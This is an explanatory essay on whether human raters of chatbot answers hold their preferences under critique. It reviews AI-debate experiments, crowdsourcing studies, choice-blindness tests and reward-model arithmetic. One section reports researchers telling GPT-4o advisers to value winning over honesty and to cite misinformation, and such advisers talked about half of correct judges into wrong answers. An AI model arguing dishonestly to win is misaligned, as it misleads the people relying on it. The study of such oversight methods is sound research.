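Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people grew more confident whenever any of the AI's claims checked out, even if its conclusion was false. This is plausible, but growing more confident in a wrong answer can be rational. Someone who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, and finds that two of its three claims are true, may have good reason to trust it more, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Also, nobody told the participants clearly what was wrong with the answer. They had to find the objection themselves, and many probably never did.

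## Do people who have already taken a position change it when argued with?

People often change their position when argued with. In the closest experiment so far, people gave an answer, heard an AI argue against it, and changed their answer 60% of the time. They gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but about half of those who started with the right answer abandoned it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. One of the 121 claims was that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness, and another was that men often have more antibodies than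 women after exposure. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles, so the researchers knew which were true.

Judges marked a claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument with the AI model GPT-4o, and then answered again. In consultancy sessions, one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In debate sessions, two advisers argued for opposite answers and attacked each other's case. The researchers told the advisers that winning mattered more than absolute honesty, and gave them reliable sources and misinformation to cite. Judges could ask questions but had no access to the sources. After discarding incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 consultancy and 448 debate sessions, averaging about 11 minutes.

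### One adviser arguing against the judge

The consultant argued against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions and for it in 225. The table shows the share of judges who changed their answer, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' published accuracy figures.

| Judges | Consultant's position | Changed, if they began wrong | Changed, if they began right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Against the judge | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 points |
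| All | For the judge | 18.9% | 10.4% | 8.5 points |
| Mainstream | Against the judge | 77.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 points |
| Mainstream | For the judge | 9.3% | 8.8% | 0.5 points |
| Sceptical | Against the judge | 72.1% | 39.1% | 33.0 points |
| Sceptical | For the judge | 27.7% | 11.9% | 15.8 points |

When the opposing consultant was right, 62 of 83 judges (75%) switched to the right answer, and when it was wrong, 71 of 140 (51%) switched to the wrong one. Selectivity, the difference between these rates, is 24 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each judge took part in several sessions.

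Despite this selectivity, the opposing consultants lowered judges' accuracy from 63% to 59%. More judges began right than wrong, so 71 of the 133 changes were from the right answer to the wrong one. Accuracy would fall further among raters who are usually right. If 80 of 100 raters began with the right answer, and raters changed their answers at the same rates as these judges, about 41 would switch to the wrong answer and 15 to the right one.

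The sessions in which the consultant supported the judge give a rough baseline, since 18.9% of judges who began wrong and 10.4% of those who began right still changed their answer. Subtracting these rates from the rates under opposition leaves a net effect of 56 points when the consultant was right and 40 points when the consultant was wrong. The difference between the two effects is 15.5 points, with a margin of error of about 16. Opposition clearly changed people's minds, but it is less clear that it did so more when the consultant was right.

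In this baseline, judges heard support for the answer they had chosen, which probably persuaded some of them to keep it. Judges asked again without any argument might have changed their answers more often, in which case the net effects would be smaller than 56 and 40 points.

Sceptics looked about twice as selective as mainstream judges, scoring 33 points to their 17. The gap arises because an incorrect consultant talked 60.5% of mainstream judges out of a right answer, but only 39.1% of sceptics. However, sceptics who began wrong were also more likely to change when the consultant agreed with them. After subtracting each group's baseline, the difference between correct and incorrect opposition is 16.5 points for mainstream judges and 17.2 for sceptics. Each opposition figure is based on only 40 to 76 sessions, so the original gap could easily be due to chance.

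People with mainstream views may have given up right answers so easily because some of those answers were little more than guesses. Someone can trust vaccines and have no idea whether men have more antibodies than women. Judges in the consultancy sessions got only 61% of claims right at first, when guessing would have got about half.

The 24 points measure whether people moved towards the truth, which isn't quite the same as whether they responded to a sound critique. A consultant could defend a true claim with a bad argument, or a false claim with accurate but selective evidence. Nobody checked each argument, so the experiment can't show whether judges recognised good reasoning.

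### Hearing both sides

Judges did better when a second adviser defended their answer. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues published imply these rates of change:

| Format | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
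| Consultancy, all sessions | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Consultancy, opposing adviser only | 75% (62 of 83) | 51% (71 of 140) |

Judges corrected about the same share of their mistakes in debate as in consultancy, but switched from right to wrong half as often. Most of this benefit went to mainstream judges, who did so in 8.6% of their debate sessions and 22.9% of their consultancy sessions. For sceptics the figures were about 11% and 15%, and their overall pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two formats.

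The comparison with opposing consultants alone is closer to what a rater does when reading a critique. Adding a defender made judges far less likely to abandon a right answer, but they also kept more of the wrong answers. If Ines read a defence of Answer A next to the critique about boiling, she would be less likely to change her mind, whether the critique was true or false.

Counting changed answers also misses some of the advisers' effect. Among mainstream judges who began wrong and stayed wrong, confidence in their answers rose by 20 points in consultancy and by 10 in debate.

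The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges didn't know much more about the claims, since their first answers were only slightly more accurate. But they may have been better at weighing arguments and had already practised on several claims. Either could explain some of the drop in harmful changes.

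Other researchers have found no benefit from showing people both sides. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports an experiment in which crowd workers answered questions about a passage they had limited time to consult. Arguments and counter-arguments did not make their answers more accurate, and accuracy fell slightly when the workers had little incentive to abstain if unsure. The workers were probably forming an opinion rather than defending one, so the result doesn't contradict the COVID-19 experiment, but it suggests that the benefit of hearing both sides depends on the task.

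### Confident people are harder to correct

Confidence in the first answer predicted who would correct a mistake. In the debate sessions, judges changed their answers at these rates:

| Confidence in the first answer | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| High (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

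The percentages imply that 16 of 26 low-confidence mistakes were corrected, compared with 23 of 69 high-confidence ones. The 28-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, so its size is very uncertain.

Among judges who started with the right answer, confidence made no consistent difference: they abandoned it about as often at high confidence as at low. So in debates, confident judges were harder to correct but no harder to mislead. The gap between how often wrong judges were corrected and how often right judges were misled fell from 50 points at low confidence to 20 at high confidence.

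In consultancy too, confident judges corrected fewer mistakes than judges with low confidence (41.9% against 53.6%), but there they also abandoned fewer right answers (26.7% against 40.7%). The correction rate therefore exceeded the abandonment rate by a similar amount in both groups, about 15 points for confident judges and 13 for those with low confidence.

Some of this stubbornness is reasonable. In the debate sessions, about 70% of high-confidence first answers were right, compared with 57% of low-confidence ones. A judge who is usually right when she feels sure should require a stronger argument before changing her answer, even though she will sometimes stick with a wrong one.

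If preference ratings work the same way, the mistakes raters are most confident about would be the hardest to correct with a critique. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" doesn't directly measure this confidence, because a rater can be certain that one answer is only slightly better. But confidence and strength of preference are probably somewhat correlated, since people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

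### Stock arguments and tailored replies

Crowdsourcing researchers had tested counter-arguments years before, as a way to get more accurate labels. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules were counter-intuitive. A national official, for example, counted as having lived in the country, but someone who only worked in a place didn't count as having lived there. Workers gave an answer, wrote a justification, read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answers.

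These workers ended with 71% of answers right, compared with 59% in a separate group that only answered once. Only about five points of that 12-point difference came after they read the opposing argument. They had already reached 66% before reading it, possibly because having to write a justification made them think harder.

Workers changed 20% of their answers after reading another worker's argument, and 46% after reading one by the researchers. About the same proportion of changes led to the right answer in both cases. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', but this difference could be due to chance. A low revision rate may therefore reflect weak arguments rather than stubborn raters.

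Bad arguments also changed people's answers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad ones. They used a readability formula to select people who wrote complex justifications, and this group's accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after reading opposing arguments. The filter had almost no effect on the accuracy of first answers, which suggests that being right initially and responding well to arguments are partly separate skills. But the researchers selected these workers after the experiment, and a later team found that the filter made little difference in pilot studies.

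*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced stock arguments with live chats between workers who disagreed. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who had discussions, compared with 6.8 points among 12 workers who read stock arguments.

Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. In 79% of cases an argument had convinced them, and in 18% they had learned something about the rules. In the discussions that ended in the right answer, workers often explained why their partner's specific answer was wrong (42%), responded to the partner's explanation (34%), or asked the partner to explain (25%).

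A tailored reply can address a person's actual reason for holding a position. Suppose Ines keeps Answer A after reading the critique because her packet of pasta also recommends a longer cooking time at altitude. The written critique can't help her further, but someone talking to her could point out that both answers recommend a longer time and that only the explanation in A is wrong.

But the chats differed from the stock arguments in other ways. Workers spent an average of 225 seconds on a discussion, including waiting, and 14 seconds on reading a stock argument and reconsidering. They earned 50 cents for a discussion and 5 cents for reconsidering alone. Workers in the chats had roughly one discussion for every question in their set, whereas the others saw an opposing argument for only about 70% of theirs. Some of the larger gain may be due to effort or to the pressure of disagreeing with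 a live person. The accuracy figures also don't show whether workers in the chats changed more answers or chose better which ones to change.

Another experiment partly rules out the idea that extra thought was enough. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) used the same task about where people had lived. Some workers discussed their disagreements in small groups before reconsidering their answers, some learned only that others disagreed with them, and some just reconsidered. Those who had discussed the question were significantly more accurate, while the other two groups did not detectably improve on the original answers. But these two groups began with only 26 and 24 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

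Chen and colleagues also tested discussion on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where a stock argument would have had to refute every alternative. The 12 workers' average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. But the experiment had no comparison group, and workers could discuss a puzzle with several partners in turn, so a right answer could spread from one conversation to the next.

The COVID-19 consultants also tailored their replies to judges' questions, yet half of the judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one when a consultant argued against them. Two differences probably explain why the workers' chats turned out differently. The workers argued for answers they had chosen themselves, while the consultants argued for whichever side they were given. The workers could also check an argument against the sentence and the written rules, which they cited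 by name in 70% of the discussions about where people had lived, whereas the judges had to trust the consultant's account of its sources. Tailoring makes an argument more persuasive, but it seems to help people reach the right answer mainly when they can check what they are told.

### When there is no right answer

These results all come from questions with a known answer, but most raters of chatbot answers have no answer key. The closest evidence on less clear-cut questions comes from the other half of Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, in which workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. After discussing a review, each worker could choose either label or declare the disagreement irresolvable.

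Groups that saw a case as subjective were much less likely to agree. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called a case subjective as when nobody did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

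Once the model controlled for these reasons, disagreements about sarcasm were not significantly harder to resolve than disagreements about where someone had lived. But workers blamed vague definitions and contradictory evidence more often in the sarcasm task, so controlling for them may remove much of the real difference in difficulty between the tasks.

How far the findings apply to preference ratings depends on why the rater preferred an answer. Ines chose A partly because she believed its explanation, and the critique challenges that belief. The experiments on factual questions are a reasonable guide to cases like hers, although she might accept the criticism and still prefer A.

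Ratings of helpfulness are less straightforward, because people can agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree on whether it is helpful. One rater may want a complete explanation, while another wants one that takes ten seconds to read. Written guidelines can settle some of these disputes. Workers who judged where people had lived said that the definition helped them agree, whereas those judging sarcasm complained that they had no instructions on what counted. If a developer's guidelines put accuracy above friendliness, a critic can cite them, and researchers can judge the critique against the same guidelines.

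Tone is even harder to study. Researchers can measure how many people change their minds about a friendly answer after reading that it is patronising, but they often can't say whether that critique is sound. Sarcasm is an imperfect stand-in because it has a right answer, since the person who wrote the review presumably knew whether they meant it seriously. People might change their minds less about tone, because no fact can prove them wrong, or more, because they have no firm reason for their first choice. None of these experiments tested which is true.

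## Why do some raters stay put, and is their preference settled?

In the COVID-19 experiment, 90 of the 223 people who heard an AI argue against their answer kept it anyway. Of these, 69 had the right answer and 21 had the wrong one. These counts don't show why they kept their answers, because a rater who found a flaw in a critique and one who skipped it are recorded the same way.

### Good reasons to stay

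Ines would be right to ignore an unsound critique, and she can also be right to keep her choice when she can't tell whether a critique is true. Suppose she is 90% sure that Answer A's explanation is correct, which is odds of nine to one. The critic is a model that objects to 80% of wrong explanations but also to 40% of correct ones. Because it is twice as likely to object to a wrong explanation as to a correct one, its objection halves the odds to 4.5 to one, or about 82%. Ines should become slightly less sure but still keep A.

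If the critic objected to only 4% of correct explanations, the same objection would cut the odds to 0.45 to one, a probability of 31%, and she should stop believing the explanation. How much a rater should change her mind therefore depends on how often the critic raises false alarms. Contractors who have seen a model invent many bugs have good reason to discount its next report.

A rater may also keep her preference because she had already taken the fault into account. Researchers can check this by asking raters to list an answer's faults before showing them the critique. If a rater listed the fault and still keeps her preference after reading the critique, she has probably weighed it. If she hadn't noticed the fault, she must have kept her preference for some other reason.

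Finally, the rater may value something the critic doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A critique about accuracy may not move a rater who wants emotional support. She would also give the same rating every time, so asking her again wouldn't reveal that she was judging something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

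### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

One less flattering explanation is biased assimilation, in which people accept welcome evidence at face value and look hard for faults in the rest. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment with 48 Stanford students, half of them firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting the opposite, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. Students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1.

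Students who supported the death penalty reported moving 0.7 points against it when they had read only the result of the study that found no deterrent effect. After they had read the methods, criticisms and replies, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour of it. The extra material seems to have given them grounds for dismissing the study. A long critique with one weak point might likewise give a rater grounds for dismissing all of it.

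Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tried to explain how this works. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material to refute it, which takes time. In their first experiment, 54 students rated short arguments for and against seven positions, such as abolishing the death penalty. As the model predicts, the students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, produced more refutations of them, and judged them weaker. The model doesn't require people to want to protect their opinions, and Edwards and Smith leave open whether they do.

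This predicts that Ines will read the critique of A slowly, think of objections to it, and find it less convincing than a rater who chose B would. That comparison would be easy to run. The extra scrutiny may not make her ratings worse, since she is more likely to notice if the critique is unsound, and a slow reading may persuade her if it is sound and she can check it. The harm comes from her examining a defence of A less carefully than a critique of it.

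The effect is also likely to be weaker for chatbot answers. Lord and colleagues picked their 48 students from a class of 151 for their strong, consistent views, whereas Ines had no opinion about either pasta answer until a minute before she chose one. Some of the students' suspicion may also have been reasonable, since a study that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be mistaken than one that agrees with it.

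### Sticking with one's own judgement

People may also underrate a critique just because it comes from someone else. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate, and let them revise their own. People generally moved towards the advice, but less than halfway. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

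If that is right, Ines should discount a critique more heavily when it says B is better without explaining why. An experimenter could test this by giving some raters only the critic's verdict and others the reasons as well. Discounting also predicts partial shifts in ratings, such as from "much better" to "slightly better".

Choosing may itself make people less responsive to later evidence. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman et al., 2015), people judged streams of numbers and, in a second experiment, visual evidence. When they had to commit to a choice partway through, the evidence that followed had less influence on their later judgements. Modelling suggested that a choice scales down the effect of all later evidence rather than simply adding a fixed bonus to the chosen option.

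These two possibilities affect selectivity differently. Suppose a sound critique would normally push Ines three points towards B, and an unsound one would push her one point. If choosing A adds a fixed bonus of one point to A, the critiques push her two points and zero, so the gap is still two. If choosing A instead halves her sensitivity, they push her 1.5 points and 0.5, and the gap shrinks to one, so she is both more stubborn and worse at telling the critiques apart.

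Kappes and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, found something similar in pairs of people who judged house prices and bet money on their answers. When a partner agreed with them, people raised their own bets more if the partner had bet a lot. When the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's bet made little difference. So a rater may respond to a critic's disagreement but overlook how confident the critic is. The study tested bets rather than arguments, though, and people may be better at noticing a strong argument than a large bet.

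Showing some raters the critique before they choose and others after would be one way to test these effects on ratings. If choosing first reduces sensitivity, the critique should affect raters less once they have chosen. The slightly smaller effects that Jordan and colleagues found in before-and-after surveys fit this prediction. The much larger effects in McDonald and Hanmer's drug-price experiment do not, perhaps because the prompt to reconsider outweighed any loss of sensitivity.

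### Not reading closely

A paid rater may keep their original rating because reading the critique takes time and changing the rating earns nothing extra. Existing data contains signs of low effort. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who rated the same chatbot reply 91 out of 100 once and 50 another time, though it only repeated the prompt word for word. The person probably hadn't read the reply when they gave it 91.

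If most raters skip the critique, revision rates should be about the same after sound critiques, unsound critiques and no critique. Stubborn raters who read the critique could produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to record reading times or ask raters to restate the objection in their own words, since a rater who can't restate it hasn't rejected it. Raters who don't want to read may also just agree with the critic, and then low effort would raise the revision rate for both sound and unsound critiques.

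Inattention probably isn't the whole explanation for unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people who had passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings, and that the inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content. But attention checks are usually easy, and someone can pass them and still skim a long answer.

### Most people move a little

If these tendencies were very strong, arguing with people would be pointless or even counterproductive, as many researchers thought for a while. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them, which they called the backfire effect.

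Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that made people believe a false claim more strongly. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier version of the study had found a backfire on one of 36 issues, the same claim about Iraq. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. The corrections addressed factual claims by politicians, so the results apply more to an error like the one in Answer A than to a rater's taste in prose.

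Arguments about policy seem to work similarly. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes an experiment in which a random half of participants read a newspaper article by a Republican senator calling for a flat tax. Among online workers, the article raised support for the tax in both parties, by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Across many such experiments, Coppock finds that a typical message moves opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and that a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

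In the death penalty study, Lord and colleagues had no group that saw different evidence, and they relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment but randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence. Participants still found unwelcome evidence less convincing, yet both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the article, none of which changes this result. So a rater may call a critique unconvincing and still like the answer a little less after reading it.

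Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that reading mixed evidence does make people's views more extreme, but infrequently. They distinguish this from moving from neutrality to a moderate view, which they describe as articulating a position. A rater who barely preferred A and likes it more after reading a critique may only then have worked out what she thinks.

Most raters can keep their preference even when a critique shifts everyone's opinion slightly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer Answer A, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve. If a critique pushes every rater a tenth of a standard deviation towards B, the share who prefer A falls to 66%. Only about one in 20 of A's supporters switches, so the persistence rate is 95%, even though the critique influenced everyone. Most of those who stayed put started too far from the dividing line for a small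 push to change which answer they preferred.

The COVID-19 judges changed their answers much more often than this, but they had three rounds of argument, and many had been close to guessing. A written critique of a chatbot answer could change many ratings or few, depending on how firmly raters preferred the answer beforehand.

### Failing to notice a reversed choice

Whether raters have a firm preference at all is a separate question. Since 2005, psychologists have tested this kind of question by secretly swapping people's choices. In the original experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

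Wu tried this with chatbot answers, in a project that also tested AI judges and reward models. He recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, he showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the answer they had just rejected. It appeared alone, less than a second after they chose.

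Participants didn't report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, but the true interval is probably a few points wider, because each person contributed four swaps and 11 people accounted for all 18 reported swaps.

One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer came to be called the morning star through an association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

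But most people didn't do this. Wu had AI models sort the justifications by the answer they referred to, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Reported that the answer was not the one they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that matched the answer they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that matched the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
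| Gave vague praise that could fit either answer | 71 (35.5%) |

Participants clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of the trials. In over a third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though the page showed a different answer. They seem to have remembered what they liked without realising that it was missing from the text, or else they noticed and said nothing, perhaps because they took the swap for a technical fault or didn't want to risk their pay. Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so "undetected" swaps in this experiment are those that participants didn't report, whether or not they noticed them.

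The pairs may also have made swaps easy to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Wu connects this to unstable labels, but the agreement rate compares different people, so it can't show that anyone's own preference was unstable. It does suggest that many pairs were close, and a person who barely preferred one answer has little reason to object when the other appears. Wu also cites an earlier experiment on moral opinions, in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps. People may be more alert when the issue matters to them.

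### How someone can defend a choice and miss its reversal

Ines could be good at defending her choices but bad at noticing when an answer has been swapped. She can defend a choice just by finding something good about the answer in front of her, but to notice a swap she has to compare that answer with her memory of what she chose.

Suppose a page shows her Answer A, labelled as her choice, with a critique of its friendly tone. She might reply that friendliness makes the explanation easier to follow. If the page instead showed Answer B with the same label and a critique of its brevity, she might say that a hungry cook wants a short answer. Both replies are reasonable because both answers have merits, but the label would determine which answer she defended.

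Persistence could therefore come from the label as much as from the answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by not showing raters their earlier choice when they ask again. They could also combine the two methods by swapping raters' choices, critiquing the answer now labelled as theirs, and asking them to choose again. If raters defended the swapped answer as often as others defended their real choice, the label would explain most of the persistence.

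Wu didn't show anyone a critique or ask them to choose again, so we can't tell from his experiment whether their preferences would have lasted. A participant who missed all four swaps might still have picked the same answer every time she saw the two side by side. Wu cites earlier work in which swapping people's choices influenced what they chose later, and a study in which reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. Choice blindness can therefore change a preference as well as expose a weak one.

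### Answers without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The researchers sort ratings into four types, shown here with scores out of 100 from PRISM. The last column is an inference from their definitions, which they did not test with critiques.

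| Type | Example of one person's scores for the same reply | Likely response to a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but has to answer | 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache | Unpredictable, and unrelated to whether the critique is sound |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Likely to move if the critique draws attention to something else, such as evasiveness |
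| Measurement artifact: the score reflects confusion or a flaw in the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Should correct the score, if the person reads it |
| Genuine preference: the person holds a real view, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Likely to move only if the critique concerns something the person cares about |

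The researchers classified 25 of their 44 conflicting repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These proportions apply only to conflicting scores. The classification also relied on judgement. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, but the rater may have had one that didn't occur to them.

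They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference:

- Does the person give the same rating at another time?
- Does the rating stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Does it stay the same when the items appear in a different order?
- Does it fit the person's ratings of related items?

The researchers tried the second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so many raters may have thought one was more harmful.

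### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. If that is right, inconsistent ratings shift the average in one direction rather than cancelling out.

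However, this analysis measured inconsistency across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, not across repeated scores for the same request. For each person, the researchers divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation among random sets of that person's scores. A ratio well below one means that the person treated a theme's requests alike.

A careful rater could do badly on this measure. If one request about self-harm asks how to avoid the risks and another asks for dangerous instructions, she should score them very differently. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a 95 will look both more consistent and stricter. This could explain some of the link between consistency and harsh ratings, even if both raters have equally real opinions.

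The appendix also gives figures that differ from the headline 18.6%. For these, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would have changed with a random half. Some close verdicts would flip anyway with only five raters at a time, so removing inconsistent raters probably has a smaller effect than 18.6% suggests. The researchers say it is an open question whether removing or down-weighting such raters would produce a better reward model.

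### Would persistence be a useful further test?

In all four consistency tests, the question stays essentially the same, so a person with a real preference should give the same answer. A critique is different because it can give the rater new information. If Ines wants a correct explanation above all, she should abandon A when she learns that its explanation is false, because she still wants a correct one.

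A rater with no opinion might keep answer A because she remembers picking it, or because she didn't read the critique. A high persistence rate therefore can't show that preferences are settled. Even high selectivity shows only that raters can weigh an argument when they see one, and they may have had no view of the answer beforehand.

Matters of taste need a different version of the test, because nobody can say which critiques are sound. Researchers could split raters who prefer a friendly answer to a blunter one into three groups. The first would read a critique of the friendly answer, the second a critique of the blunter answer, and the third no critique. Suppose 40% of the first group switched, along with 38% of the second and 12% of the third. Most of the switching would have little to do with which answer the critique attacked, and the preference for friendliness would look weak. If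 the figures were 15%, 10% and 12%, the preference would look much firmer.

Such a test could be fairly cheap if a developer already repeats some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each costs $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. A developer could attach sound critiques to 125 repeats and unsound ones to another 125, and leave the other 250 without critiques as the re-rating baseline. Writing and checking the critiques would cost extra, possibly more than the repeats.

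With revision rates of around 30%, this would measure selectivity for the whole group to within about 11 points. But in the example, five raters do 2,000 items each, so each would see only about 25 critiques of each kind, and the margin of error for one person would be around 25 points. A developer could learn whether its raters as a group respond to good arguments, but would have too little evidence to dismiss any one of them for being stubborn.

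## What does a reward model learn from ratings that argument does not move?

A reward model learns to favour whatever most raters preferred when they rated. Whether those preferences withstand counter-argument affects the model only if a developer shows raters a critique and trains on the choices they make after reading it. Even then, the new ratings may not change which answer the model favours.

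### How many raters have to switch

Suppose a share q of raters prefers a flawed answer. They all read a sound critique of it, which moves a share m of them to the better answer, and nobody moves the other way. The share who still prefer the flawed answer is q(1 − m). If the reward model fits the ratings exactly, the reward gap between the two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds:

gap before the critique = ln[q / (1 − q)]

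gap after the critique = ln[q(1 − m) / (1 − q(1 − m))]

With q = 0.8 and m = 0.25, support for the flawed answer falls from 80% to 60%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.41. A quarter of its supporters have left, but the flawed answer still wins. The order reverses only if support drops below half, which requires:

m > 1 − 1/(2q)

For q = 0.8, more than 37.5% of the flawed answer's supporters have to switch. Larger majorities are harder to overturn, though the required share never exceeds half:

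| Raters who first prefer the flawed answer | Share of them who must switch to reverse the order |
|---|---|
| 55% | More than 9% |
| 60% | More than 17% |
| 70% | More than 29% |
| 80% | More than 37.5% |
| 90% | More than 44% |

Revision rates in the counter-argument experiments fell on both sides of these thresholds. In the *MicroTalk* study, the 20% revision rate after another worker's argument would overturn a majority of up to 62.5%, and the 46% rate after the researchers' arguments would overturn one of up to 93%. These rates are a rough guide because they include workers who abandoned right answers.

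Assuming that nobody moves the other way is also optimistic. If 12% of the better answer's supporters switch to the flawed one when they rate again, support for the flawed answer falls to 62.4% instead of 60%, and the threshold rises from 37.5% to 40.5%.

In practice, most pairs get only one rating, so the reward model has to learn what the winners of thousands of different pairs have in common. If friendly, wrong answers beat curt, correct ones in 80% of such pairs, the same arithmetic applies to the whole group. The model may then learn to reward friendliness itself, in which case it will also overrate friendly answers to questions about tax or medicine.

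### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Collecting more ratings corrects random mistakes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the better answer, but one label in five is flipped at random, perhaps because people click the wrong button. The share of labels that favour the better answer is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but still favours the better answer. A majority of five labels favours that answer about 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 99% of the time.

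An error rate of one label in five is plausible. If each rating had a 20% chance of being the opposite of the rater's real preference, two ratings by the same person would disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. That happens to match the share of choices that people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study did not repeat. So a reward model can learn the right order from quite unstable ratings, as long as the errors are random.

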